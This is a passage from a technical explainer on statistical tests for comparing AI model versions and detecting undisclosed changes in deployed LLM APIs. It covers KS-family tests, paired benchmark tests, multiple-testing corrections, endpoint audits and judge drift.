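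This is a problem for model updates, which can break a small share of answers and leave the rest unchanged. New failures on 5% of items can move the distribution function by at most 0.05 at any point. The critical gap falls to 0.05 only at about 1,475 scores per version, and even then the test could miss the change nearly half the time.

A test for a narrower kind of change needs far fewer scores. Suppose the evaluator decides in advance to count scores below a certain level, and all of the new version's broken answers score below it while none of the old version's answers do. With 120 scores per version, six broken answers from the new version give a two-sided p-value of 0.029.

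### Six other statistics

Write $g(t) = F_m(t) - G_n(t)$ for the gap between the two empirical distribution functions, $H(t)$ for the empirical distribution function of the pooled scores $z_1, \dots, z_N$, and $N$ for $m+n$. The main alternatives to $D$ are:

| Test | Statistic | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Mann–Whitney | $U$ = number of old–new pairs in which the new score is higher (ties count half) | a general rise or fall |
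| Wilcoxon signed-rank | $W^+$ = sum of the ranks of the positive differences | a general rise or fall on shared items |
| Cramér–von Mises | $\frac{mn}{N^2}\sum_k g(z_k)^2$ | moderate gaps over much of the scale |
| Anderson–Darling | $\frac{mn}{N^2}\sum_k \frac{g(z_k)^2}{H(z_k)[1-H(z_k)]}$ | the same, with more weight on the tails |
| Kuiper | $V = D^+ + D^-$ | changes in spread |
| Weighted KS | $\max_t\,\lvert g(t)\rvert\,\{H(t)[1-H(t)]\}^{-\nu}$ | a single large gap, increasingly in the tails as $\nu$ grows |

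The Anderson–Darling sum and the weighted KS maximum leave out the highest score, where $H = 1$ and the gap is zero.

The Mann–Whitney test can use the same grid paths as the KS test. An upward step taken after $i$ old scores means that a new score beats those $i$, so it adds $i$ to $U$. If $N(i,j,u)$ is the number of paths to $(i,j)$ with a running total of $u$, then

$$N(i,j,u) = N(i-1,j,u) + N(i,j-1,u-i).$$

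The p-value is the share of complete paths whose $U$ is at least as far from $mn/2$ as the observed one.

The signed-rank test is for two versions scored on the same items. It takes the difference on each item, drops the zeros and ranks the rest by size. With $n$ untied, nonzero differences, all $2^n$ patterns of signs are equally likely under the item-by-item null. The number of patterns with a rank sum of $w$ follows from

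$$c_k(w) = c_{k-1}(w) + c_{k-1}(w-k),$$

because the difference with rank $k$ either adds $k$ to the sum or adds nothing.

Suppose the scores on eight items change by +0.12, +0.09, +0.07, +0.05, +0.04, +0.03, −0.02 and −0.01. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks these changes by absolute size, so the two declines have ranks 2 and 1, which sum to 3. Five of the 256 possible sign patterns give a sum of 3 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 10/256, or 0.039. The sign test uses only the counts of six increases and two declines, and its two-sided p-value is 0.29.

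The method for $U$ also works for the Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling statistics, but counting the paths inside a corridor does not. The gap at each grid point depends only on $i$ and $j$, so a program can keep a separate count of paths for every running total. The number of possible totals grows quickly with sample size, so random reassignment is simpler unless the samples are small.

Weighted KS tests need only a small change to the usual count. The weight depends on how many scores the path has passed, so the boundaries curve but the recursion stays the same. Setting $\nu = 0$ gives the ordinary KS test, while $\nu = 1/2$ divides each gap by a multiple of its standard deviation under the null hypothesis, which removes the bias towards the median.

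For Kuiper's test, Dimitrova and colleagues add up the number of paths inside every corridor of a given total width, wherever the diagonal lies within it, then subtract the same total for corridors one step narrower. Each path that fits in the wider corridor fits in exactly one more position of it than of the narrower one, so the subtraction counts each path once. Their R function `Kuiper2sample` applies this method to data with or without ties.

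### The same scores under six tests

Suppose the old version has five scores (0.50, 0.53, 0.55, 0.60, 0.62), and there are two candidates to replace it. Candidate B scores 0.57, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.79, which is generally higher. Candidate C scores 0.31, 0.42, 0.68, 0.75 and 0.83, so all its scores lie outside the old version's range, two below and three above. There are 252 possible orderings of five scores against five, and counting them gives these exact two-sided p-values:

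| Test | Candidate B (higher) | Candidate C (more spread out) |
|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.079 | 0.357 |
| Weighted KS, $\nu = 1/2$ | 0.079 | 0.286 |
| Mann–Whitney | 0.032 | 0.690 |
| Cramér–von Mises | 0.032 | 0.262 |
| Anderson–Darling | 0.032 | 0.198 |
| Kuiper | 0.278 | 0.040 |

The KS test finds neither change significant at the 5% level. Mann–Whitney detects B's rise but barely responds to C's change in spread, because C's high scores offset its low ones. Kuiper's test detects the change in spread but not the rise. For C, the gap is 2/5 in one direction and 3/5 in the other, so $V = 1$, the largest possible value. For B, the gap is all in one direction, so $V = D$, but $V$ has a higher critical value because its null distribution allows for gaps in both directions. In large samples, the critical value at the 5% level is about $1.75\sqrt{2/n}$ for $V$, compared with $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ for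 $D$.

In samples this small, Kuiper's test also can't give a p-value below 10/252, or 0.040, even if every new score is higher than every old one. Ten of the 252 possible orderings have $V = 1$, the largest value the statistic can take.

The difference can be larger with rubric grades. In the example with ten grades per version, the grade counts were 1, 8 and 1 for one version and 4, 2 and 4 for the other, and the KS test gave a p-value of 0.50. Kuiper's statistic is $0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$, and 4,252 of the 184,756 label assignments give a value at least that large, so its p-value is 0.023. An ordinary chi-square test on the six counts gives about 0.027. The Cramér–von Mises test, with one squared gap for each distinct grade, gives 0.14, and Mann–Whitney gives 1. Weighting the KS statistic doesn't change its p-value here, because the two thresholds are equally far from the ends of the pooled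 distribution.

With pass/fail marks, the choice among the two-sample statistics in the table doesn't matter. For a fixed pool of marks, each one increases with the absolute difference between the two versions' pass rates, so they all give the same exact permutation p-value.

### What the power studies found

Dimitrova and colleagues compared Kuiper's test with several weighted KS tests at different sample-size ratios. For discrete observations, they found that Kuiper's test had significantly higher power than the KS test, whichever weight they used. The rubric example shows how large this advantage can be. But the advantage can't hold for every discrete change, since the tests are equivalent for pass/fail marks and Kuiper's is at a disadvantage when all the grades move the same way.

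They also report that a suitable weight can improve the KS test's power considerably. They cite Finner and Gontscharuk, who found that, for normal distributions with different means and variances, power peaks when $\nu$ is between 0.3 and 0.6. RDocumentation attributes another option to Büning, $W(t) = 1/\sqrt{t(2-t)}$, which is intended for left-skewed, heavy-tailed data. It more than triples the weight of a gap at the 5th percentile and barely changes the weight of one at the 95th. This weight function looks well suited to an evaluator mainly worried about new failures.

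Linden (2026), in *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramér–von Mises, and Anderson–Darling Tests*, simulated three kinds of difference between groups. The KS test was the most powerful for differences in the centre of the distribution, Anderson–Darling was strong for differences in the tails, and both Anderson–Darling and Cramér–von Mises were more powerful than KS when the difference was diffuse. These rankings are a rough guide to unweighted benchmark scores, because they come from medical statistics, where each observation carries a weight, and the results for central differences changed when the weights were estimated from the data.

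Rolke (2024), in *Simulation Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data*, concluded that no single test can be relied on. The following powers, in percent, are for the one-sample problem, where the test compares data with a specified distribution. Each row uses a departure large enough for at least one of the tests in the study to reach about 80%:

| Departure | KS | Cramér–von Mises | Anderson–Darling |
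|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, shifted | 71 | 80 | 82 |
| Normal, stretched | 32 | 37 | 70 |
| Normal, outliers on both sides | 10 | 12 | 36 |
| Uniform, with a bump | 46 | 36 | 32 |

KS did only moderately worse on the shift and did best of the three on the bump, a local change. It detected stretching and outliers poorly.

Rolke's one-sample figures for Kuiper's test on continuous data are identical to those for KS and should be ignored. The formula printed for that case adds two absolute gaps, which makes it roughly twice the KS statistic. The two-sample formula is correct, and Rolke includes Kuiper's test in the small sets of tests he recommends for two-sample problems with continuous or discrete data. The set for discrete data also includes Anderson–Darling, a chi-square test with few bins and a test by Zhang. However, Rolke (2025), in *Rgof and R2sample*, warns that Zhang's tests never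 achieve the correct error rate on discrete data, so rubric users should leave that one out.

### Simulations built for AI evaluations

The simulations behind evalstats, Arawjo's software package, are closer to an evaluator's situation. They cover paired comparisons on small benchmarks with pass/fail marks, continuous scores from 0 to 1, and rubric grades from 1 to 5. The synthetic scores include awkward cases such as pass rates of 2% and 98%, scores clustered at zero, and grades split between the two extremes. Arawjo varied the correlation between the two versions' scores and set the true difference to 0, 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations.

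For pairwise p-values, each setting had 300 simulated data sets, with 20 to 100 items apiece. Averaged over the synthetic settings, the main tests performed as follows at the 5% level:

| Scores | Test | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | exact McNemar | 1.0% | 28% |
| Pass/fail | McNemar with mid-p-value | 1.9% | 33% |
| Pass/fail | paired t-test | 2.8% | 37% |
| Continuous | sign test | 3.2% | 44% |
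| Continuous | Wilcoxon signed-rank | 4.8% | 54% |
| Continuous | paired t-test | 4.9% | 54% |
| Continuous | bootstrap | 6.6% | 58% |
| Rubric | sign test | 2.5% | 41% |
| Rubric | Wilcoxon signed-rank | 4.1% | 47% |
| Rubric | paired t-test | 4.7% | 49% |
| Rubric | bootstrap | 5.7% | 52% |

Part of the bootstrap's apparent power advantage comes from rejecting true null hypotheses too often. The signed-rank test and the t-test have similar power on synthetic scores. On real continuous benchmark data, the t-test had slightly higher power, at 73% against 70% for the signed-rank test.

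Arawjo also reports the highest false-positive rate in any single setting. On continuous scores, it was 9.7% for the signed-rank test and 9.3% for the permutation test, but 300 data sets are too few to estimate these rates reliably. The permutation test's true false-positive rate cannot exceed 5% when the scores are exchangeable.

evalstats uses the signed-rank test by default for continuous and rubric scores, and McNemar's mid-p-value for pass/fail marks. The signed-rank test had slightly more power on pass/fail marks too, but it disagreed with the confidence interval the package prints beside it about three times as often as McNemar's. For comparisons among several versions, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf correction with 30 or more items and Shaffer's with fewer.

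The list of pairwise tests does not include the KS, Kuiper, Cramér–von Mises or Anderson–Darling tests. Every simulated difference was a shift in the mean, so including them would not have tested them fairly. The results are good evidence about which test to use for detecting a shift, but they do not cover changes in spread or in the tails.

Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap confidence intervals with fewer than 100 items. For the difference between two pass rates, the ordinary bootstrap's nominal 95% interval contained the true value 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. The bootstrap can only resample differences observed in the sample. If two versions disagree on 10% of items in the long run, a sample of 15 items contains no disagreement about 21% of the time. Every resample then gives a difference of zero, so the interval has zero width.

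For paired pass/fail marks, the recommended alternative is the Bonett–Price interval, which covered the true value 98% of the time on average and at least 92% of the time in every synthetic setting. The bootstrap did better on real benchmark data than on synthetic data, with coverage rising from 83% with 15 items to 95% with 80, so the synthetic figures partly reflect deliberately extreme cases. For continuous scores, evalstats uses a t-interval on a transformed scale, and for rubrics it uses a Bayesian interval.

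The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo says this cut-off is only loosely informed by the simulations, in which false positives were hardest to control at that size without losing power. Exact tests are valid without such a minimum. An evaluator with ten items can run an exact signed-rank test, although it will detect only large or very consistent changes.

### Testing the distribution or estimating the mean

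Arawjo's package emphasizes confidence intervals on mean differences and makes p-values optional, which is the right priority for most decisions about releasing an update. A developer who can tolerate a loss of one point needs to know whether the loss could plausibly be five, and a p-value for $D$ doesn't show that. With very large samples, even a difference too small to matter can produce a small p-value. Rolke gives an example with 100,000 scores per group and a true shift of 0.02 standard deviations, which few users would notice. The shift was still significant on all three tests, with p-values of 0.011 for KS, 0.005 for Cramér–von Mises and 0.001 for Anderson–Darling.

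A rank test does not replace an interval on the mean, even though evalstats prints the two together. Suppose nine items improve by 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.09, and a tenth falls by 0.60. The mean falls by 0.015, but the sign test shows a significant excess of improvements (p = 0.021), and the signed-rank result is in the same direction (p = 0.084). Which result matters depends on whether one bad failure outweighs nine small gains.

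Comparing means can also miss changes that leave the mean alone. For the two versions with ten rubric grades each, an interval for the difference in means would be centred on zero. Whole-distribution tests are useful when such a change would affect the decision and the evaluator can't say in advance what form it will take. For continuous scores from separate samples, Anderson–Darling is usually a better general choice than KS, and Kuiper's test is better if the main concern is spread. When both versions answer the same items, labels must be swapped within items for any of these statistics, and a test of the per-item differences should remain the main analysis.

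Evaluators often know which part of the scale matters. If a product can't use answers graded below 3, the relevant quantity is the share of answers below 3. Treating each answer as a pass or a fail at that threshold gives a confidence interval for the change in that share, and avoids the power loss that comes from searching the whole scale with the KS test.

### Choosing the statistic after seeing the scores

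Each test is good at different things, but running them all and reporting the smallest p-value raises the false-positive rate. In the example with five scores per version, the KS and weighted KS tests each reject at the 5% level for 2 of the 252 orderings, Mann–Whitney for 8, Kuiper for 10, and Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling for 12 each. No test's size exceeds 4.8%. But at least one test rejects for 20 of the orderings, so an evaluator who reports the smallest p-value rejects a true null hypothesis 7.9% of the time.

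Rolke's remedy treats the smallest p-value as a test statistic. The program generates many data sets under the null hypothesis, runs all the tests on each, and records the smallest p-value. The corrected p-value is the share of these minimums at or below the observed minimum. In one of Rolke's examples, the smallest of four p-values was 0.08 and the corrected value was 0.23.

With five scores per version, we can compute the corrected p-values exactly by counting orderings. Candidate C's smallest p-value was 0.040, from Kuiper's test. At least one of the six tests gives a p-value that low for 16 of the 252 orderings, so the corrected p-value is 0.063 and the change is no longer significant. Candidate B's p-value stays at 0.032 because the three tests that gave it reach that value on the same eight orderings, and the other tests don't reach it on any additional ones. The Bonferroni correction,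 which multiplies by six, would give 0.24 for C and 0.19 for B, which is much too severe for tests that overlap this heavily.

The correction works only if the evaluator lists every test they considered. Someone who plots the scores, notices that the new version looks more spread out and then runs only Kuiper's test has made the same kind of selection, but without a list of the alternatives, the correction can't be applied. The evaluator should therefore name the main statistic, or the full set to be combined, before the new version's scores arrive.

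## Detecting a change in a deployed model

Many companies use a language model through a provider's API, which takes a prompt and returns a response. The provider can change the model without telling customers, for instance by quantizing it to save money. Responses can also change by accident. As Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), infrastructure bugs degraded the responses of Anthropic's Claude models in 2025, affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak, and went undetected for weeks.

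A customer can look for changes in a deployed model by collecting responses at two times and comparing their scores. This fits the assumptions of a two-sample test better than most benchmark comparisons do, because the customer chooses the prompts and can draw fresh responses.

### Which samples are independent

If the customer sends one prompt many times at a fixed temperature, each response is a separate draw from the same distribution, so the scores are i.i.d. until the model changes. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, argues that repeated scores are not i.i.d. because each word in a response depends on the words before it and because runs share a prompt. Dependence between words does not make the scores depend on each other if each response gives one score. The shared prompt matters only when the customer pools scores from several prompts.

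The customer can also pick a prompt at random for every request, either from a stream of new prompts or from a fixed list. The scores are again i.i.d., but the prompts must come from the same source both times. If the customer samples live traffic and users start asking harder questions, the test will detect that change even if the model is the same.

Sending every prompt on a fixed list a set number of times is the same design as repeated runs of a benchmark, so the scores are not i.i.d. The pooled KS test is conservative under the item-by-item null, which holds that the model has not changed on any prompt. Computing the p-value by shuffling the two date labels among the responses to each prompt makes the test exact.

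All these designs can fail if the provider caches responses or if the server's workload affects the responses. Chauvin and colleagues cite evidence that run-to-run differences arise because servers process requests in batches of varying size. A customer who collects one sample at a busy hour and the other at a quiet one may mistake the difference in workload for a change in the model, so both samples should cover similar periods.

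### Word counts and other features of text

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) applied the KS test to simple features of generated text, such as word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They used 44 prompts, each asking for a fictional review, news story or tweet, and collected 22,000 texts from each of five OpenAI completion models. OpenAI retired four of the five in January 2024.

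One feature was perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to another model, in this case GPT-2. Between neighbouring models in the series, $D$ for perplexity ranged from 0.18 to 0.52, far more than chance would explain. When the researchers split one model's texts into halves of 11,000, $D$ was at most 0.015 and no p-value was below 0.23. Word count also separated the models well with 8,800 texts each, but the frequency of common verbs failed to separate some pairs even with 22,000.

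A model might change while the customer is still collecting texts, so Dima and colleagues also tested mixed samples, replacing a small share of one model's texts with texts from its successor. With 11,000 texts per sample, comparing word counts detected a 3% replacement in 97% of comparisons and a 2% replacement in none. With 22,000 texts per sample, it detected a 2% replacement in 84% of comparisons and a 1% replacement in none.

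These figures probably overstate the method's sensitivity. For a 1% replacement, the perplexity comparison gave $D = 0.003$ and a p-value that rounds to 1.000. Two independent samples of 22,000 would give a $D$ of about 0.008 on average even if nothing had changed, and a p-value that high less than once in a thousand comparisons. The samples therefore seem to have shared most of their texts, which removes nearly all the sampling noise. This overlap would also explain why the detection rate fell from 97% to zero in a single step.

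The detection thresholds imply a gap of about 0.65 between the two models' word-count distributions. Replacing 3% of one model's texts with the other's would then produce a gap of 0.0195, barely above the critical value of 0.0183 for 11,000 texts per sample. We estimate that with fresh, independent samples, the test would detect this change only somewhat more than half the time.

### Combining several features

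Testing eleven features at the 5% level gives up to eleven chances of a false alarm. Dima and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, so each feature needs a p-value of 0.0045 or less. The correction remains valid however strongly the features depend on one another, but it raises the critical gap by 28%. With 11,000 texts per sample, the combined test detected every 4% replacement but no 3% replacements. However, the customer doesn't have to know beforehand that word count is the most useful feature.

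They also tried Fisher's method on the p-values for word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. For $k$ tests, it computes

$$\Psi = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_i$$

and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. This distribution is correct only if the p-values are independent. Dima and colleagues call the three features "arguably independent", but all three come from the same texts, and the researchers themselves note that measures of vocabulary are sensitive to text length.

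In the worst case, the three p-values are always equal. $\Psi$ then reaches its 5% cut-off of 12.59 whenever the shared p-value is 0.123 or lower, so the test would give a false alarm 12.3% of the time instead of 5%. A permutation test avoids this problem because it shuffles the labels of whole texts, so the shuffled data contain the same dependence as the real data. After each shuffle, it recomputes every feature's p-value and uses $\Psi$ as the statistic.

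### Comparing the responses directly

A feature such as word count can miss a change that leaves it alone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the responses themselves using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD requires a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two responses. If $\bar k_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two different responses in the reference sample, $\bar k_{QQ}$ the same for the API's sample, and $\bar k_{PQ}$ the average similarity across the two samples, the estimate is

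$$\widehat{\text{MMD}} = \bar k_{PP} + \bar k_{QQ} - 2\,\bar k_{PQ}.$$

It is large when responses resemble others from their own sample more than those from the other sample.

A kernel that counts only identical responses would be nearly useless for long texts, because two long responses seldom match exactly. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token, a word or part of a word. Suppose that the reference model answers a prompt with "the red car" and "the red bus", and the API answers it with "a blue car" and "a blue bus". Taking similarity as the share of matching positions, there are three ways to split the four responses into pairs:

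| One group | Other group | Similarity within each group | Average similarity between groups | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the red car, the red bus | a blue car, a blue bus | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 |
| the red car, a blue car | the red bus, a blue bus | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| the red car, a blue bus | the red bus, a blue car | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |

The first row, the observed split, has the largest MMD of the three, so the exact permutation p-value is 1/3. In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues had unlimited access to the reference model, so they drew new pairs of samples from it to find the null distribution. Permutation gave similar results.

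The experiments used 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses per prompt from each source, with responses of up to 50 tokens. At the 5% level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been quantized or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical signature). It was much weaker against fp16, a mild reduction in numerical precision. The test also detected fine-tuning on a thousand examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia.

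In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the published weights at both full and fp16 precision, and only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected. With a level of 1% per endpoint, even one false flag among the 31 was unlikely. They flagged 11, including all four from Perplexity. Auditing each endpoint cost at most a dollar or two. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

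### One request per prompt

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, worried that a dishonest provider could recognise repeated prompts and answer them with the genuine model. Their test sends each prompt to the API only once and generates 100 responses to it from a trusted local copy. Each response gets a score based on how highly the local model ranks each of its tokens. The test then computes

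$$r = \frac{\text{reference scores below the API's} + U \times \text{reference scores equal to it}}{100},$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1, as in a randomised p-value.

If the API serves the same model, $r$ is almost uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every prompt. Its values across prompts are therefore close to i.i.d., even if the prompts produce very different scores. A one-sample Cramér–von Mises test can then check whether the values of $r$ from 100 prompts are uniformly distributed.

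Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the MMD and with a KS test that pooled the scores from all prompts. They let the share of requests that went to a quantized substitute vary from 0 to 1, and averaged the power over that range:

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD | Pooled KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
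| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Llama, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |

No test detected 8-bit quantization reliably. The low figures for KS are due more to the pooling than to the statistic. When the API and the reference were the same model on different graphics processors, the pooled KS test rejected at most 0.4% of the time at the 5% level, because it treated the differences between prompts as noise. A KS test on the values of $r$ would not have this problem.

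In the same comparison, the other two tests rejected too often, the rank-based test 6–9% of the time and the MMD test 8–14%. Small numerical differences between the processors may explain this. The rank-based test also needs a local copy of the model, so it works only for models with published weights.

### Prompts with tied answers

Chauvin and colleagues made monitoring much cheaper by choosing unusually sensitive prompts. A model gives each possible next token a numerical score, and if the top two scores differ by $\Delta$, the model prefers the leader to the runner-up at temperature $T$ with probability

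$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}.$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with equal logits, and an update moves the logits 0.01 apart. At temperature 1, the favored token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge sample to detect. At temperature 0.001, it rises from 50% to over 99.99%. If one token's logit had already been higher by 1, the same update would have no visible effect at temperature 0.001.

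Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and variable server conditions produce many near-ties that behave like exact ties. To find them, Chauvin and colleagues send random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep the prompts that produce more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They then collect 50 reference answers to each of five prompts. For each later check, they collect only three new answers per prompt and average the distance between the old and new answer frequencies.

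On a benchmark of slightly altered models, the method achieved an AUC of 0.9, so a changed model received a higher detection score than an unchanged one 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The closest competitor that also used only output text, a version of the MMD test, achieved an AUC of 0.88 and would cost $67 a year.

The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold, so the AUC does not give it. Suppose each of the five prompts splits evenly between two answers. Three fresh answers to one prompt all agree a quarter of the time, so this happens for all five prompts in one check out of 1,024. The average distance then reaches 0.5, the threshold that Chauvin and colleagues used on live endpoints, so hourly checks would reach it by chance about nine times a year. They avoided this problem by requiring the distance to stay below 0.5 for at least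 four days and then above it for another four.

Daily checks over 23 days detected such a change on 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger model.

### Testing every day

Daily testing produces false alarms even when each test is exact. If a customer runs an independent test at the 5% level every day and the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. Over a year, the customer should expect about 18 false alarms. Testing eleven metrics a day would raise that to about 200.

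The Bonferroni correction works for a fixed number of tests, but it requires larger gaps. With 1,000 untied scores per sample, the KS test needs the following:

| Plan | Level for each test | Critical gap |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.05 | 0.061 |
| One metric, daily for a year | 0.00014 | 0.098 |
| Eleven metrics, daily for a year | 0.000012 | 0.109 |

The Bonferroni correction is unnecessarily strict when successive tests share data, as when each compares the last seven days with the seven before. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) addresses such overlapping windows in patient monitoring, using simulation to set a threshold that controls the probability of any false alarm within a moving period.

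If the monitoring has no planned end, the levels can shrink over time so that their sum stays below 5%. For example, the level on day $t$ can be $0.05/[t(t+1)]$. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) uses both Bonferroni and schedules of this kind when a monitor repeatedly renews its guarantees. Without either correction, if each renewal has a 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure grows towards certainty. Late changes are harder to detect with a shrinking schedule, because the level keeps falling and in this example is below one in a million by day 365.

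Sequential tests avoid fixed dates. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes one based on betting. The test starts with a wealth of 1, sends each prompt to both versions, and uses a small neural network to bet on how their scores will differ. If the versions behave alike, the bets are fair or worse, so expected wealth never exceeds 1, and the probability that wealth *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The customer can therefore check the wealth after every prompt and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

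A simpler bet works for pass/fail marks. Each time an item's mark changes, the tester stakes half the current wealth on the change being a loss (pass to fail). Wealth is multiplied by 1.5 after a loss and by 0.5 after a gain. Eight losses in a row bring it to 25.6, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis. The one-sided exact McNemar test needs only five, but it can be run only once, at a sample size fixed in advance.

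*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) applies the same principle to API endpoints, using statistics called e-values and a fixed set of prompts. The auditing test also lets the customer set a tolerance, so differences too small to matter don't eventually trigger an alarm.

A betting test can be slow to detect a change that follows a long period without one. After 20 gains and 20 losses, wealth in the simple scheme is about 0.003, and it would then take 22 consecutive losses to reach 20. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats monitoring as change-point detection, which aims to limit both false alarms and the delay in detecting a real change. Restarting the wealth at 1 whenever it falls below 1 shortens the delay, but the customer then loses the 5% limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm and has to limit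 how often false alarms occur instead.

### What the alarm does not identify

Dima and colleagues wrongly describe the KS p-value as the probability that two samples came from the same model. The p-value also doesn't show the cause or direction of a change. In one of their experiments, they generated 3,000 book reviews from Llama 3 70B with an ordinary system prompt, and 3,000 more after adding an instruction to ignore the statement that it was the "brightest and happiest" model ever. They repeated a single prompt, so the scores met the independence assumption. The sentiment scores differed with a p-value of about $10^{-25}$, but that value didn't show that the average had fallen, from 0.58 to 0.48.

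A test can reject an endpoint for a trivial reason. In the audit by Zhu and colleagues, the MMD test rejected one Mistral endpoint every time because its responses lacked a leading space. After they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

Even a real change in the model may not be a substitution. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes a provider that swaps one model for another from one whose configuration drifts while the model's name stays the same. When the configuration drifts, the provider may believe that nothing has changed. Identifying a substitute requires comparing the responses with those of specific candidate models.

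### When the judge changes

If a language model grades the responses, an update to that judge may cause an alarm. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges grade the same 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. In five comparisons between an older and a newer judge, the average grade shifted by 19 to 133 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 graded 133 points lower than 4.5. A customer who switched the judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 midway through monitoring would see a large drop in scores even if the quality of the responses had not changed.

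The remedy is to keep some old responses and have both the old and new judges grade them. Sunkavalli found that regrading 20 essays and applying a paired t-test detected each of the four largest shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays. If the old judge is no longer available, its saved grades can be used instead. These grades are worth saving early, since one of Sunkavalli's judges became inaccessible during the study.

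An unchanged judge can also give misleading grades. Many judges favour longer answers, so a new version may get higher grades just by writing more. A permutation test on those grades is still exact for the hypothesis that the judge's grades have the same distribution for both versions, but it is not valid for the hypothesis that human graders would see no difference in quality, which is usually what the customer wants to know about.

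In simulations of biased judges, Arawjo found that tests on raw judge scores rejected this second hypothesis far too often, even when the judges agreed closely with human graders. For rubric grades, false positives were most frequent when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". For pass/fail marks, greater agreement reduced false positives, but a judge with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81 could still produce a false-positive rate of about 37%.

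Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human grades to estimate the judge's error. Suppose the judge's average grade rises by 0.30 between versions over 1,000 items. On 50 of those items, the judge's average rises by 0.28 and the human graders' average by 0.03. The judge overstated the improvement by 0.25 on those 50 items, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. Its confidence interval must also account for having only 50 human-graded items. Arawjo's software gives less weight to judges that track human grades poorly, and Arawjo advises using at least 30 human grades per version. The human-graded items must be a random sample and must not have been used to tune the judge. If they were used for tuning, the correction would underestimate the judge's error on the other items.
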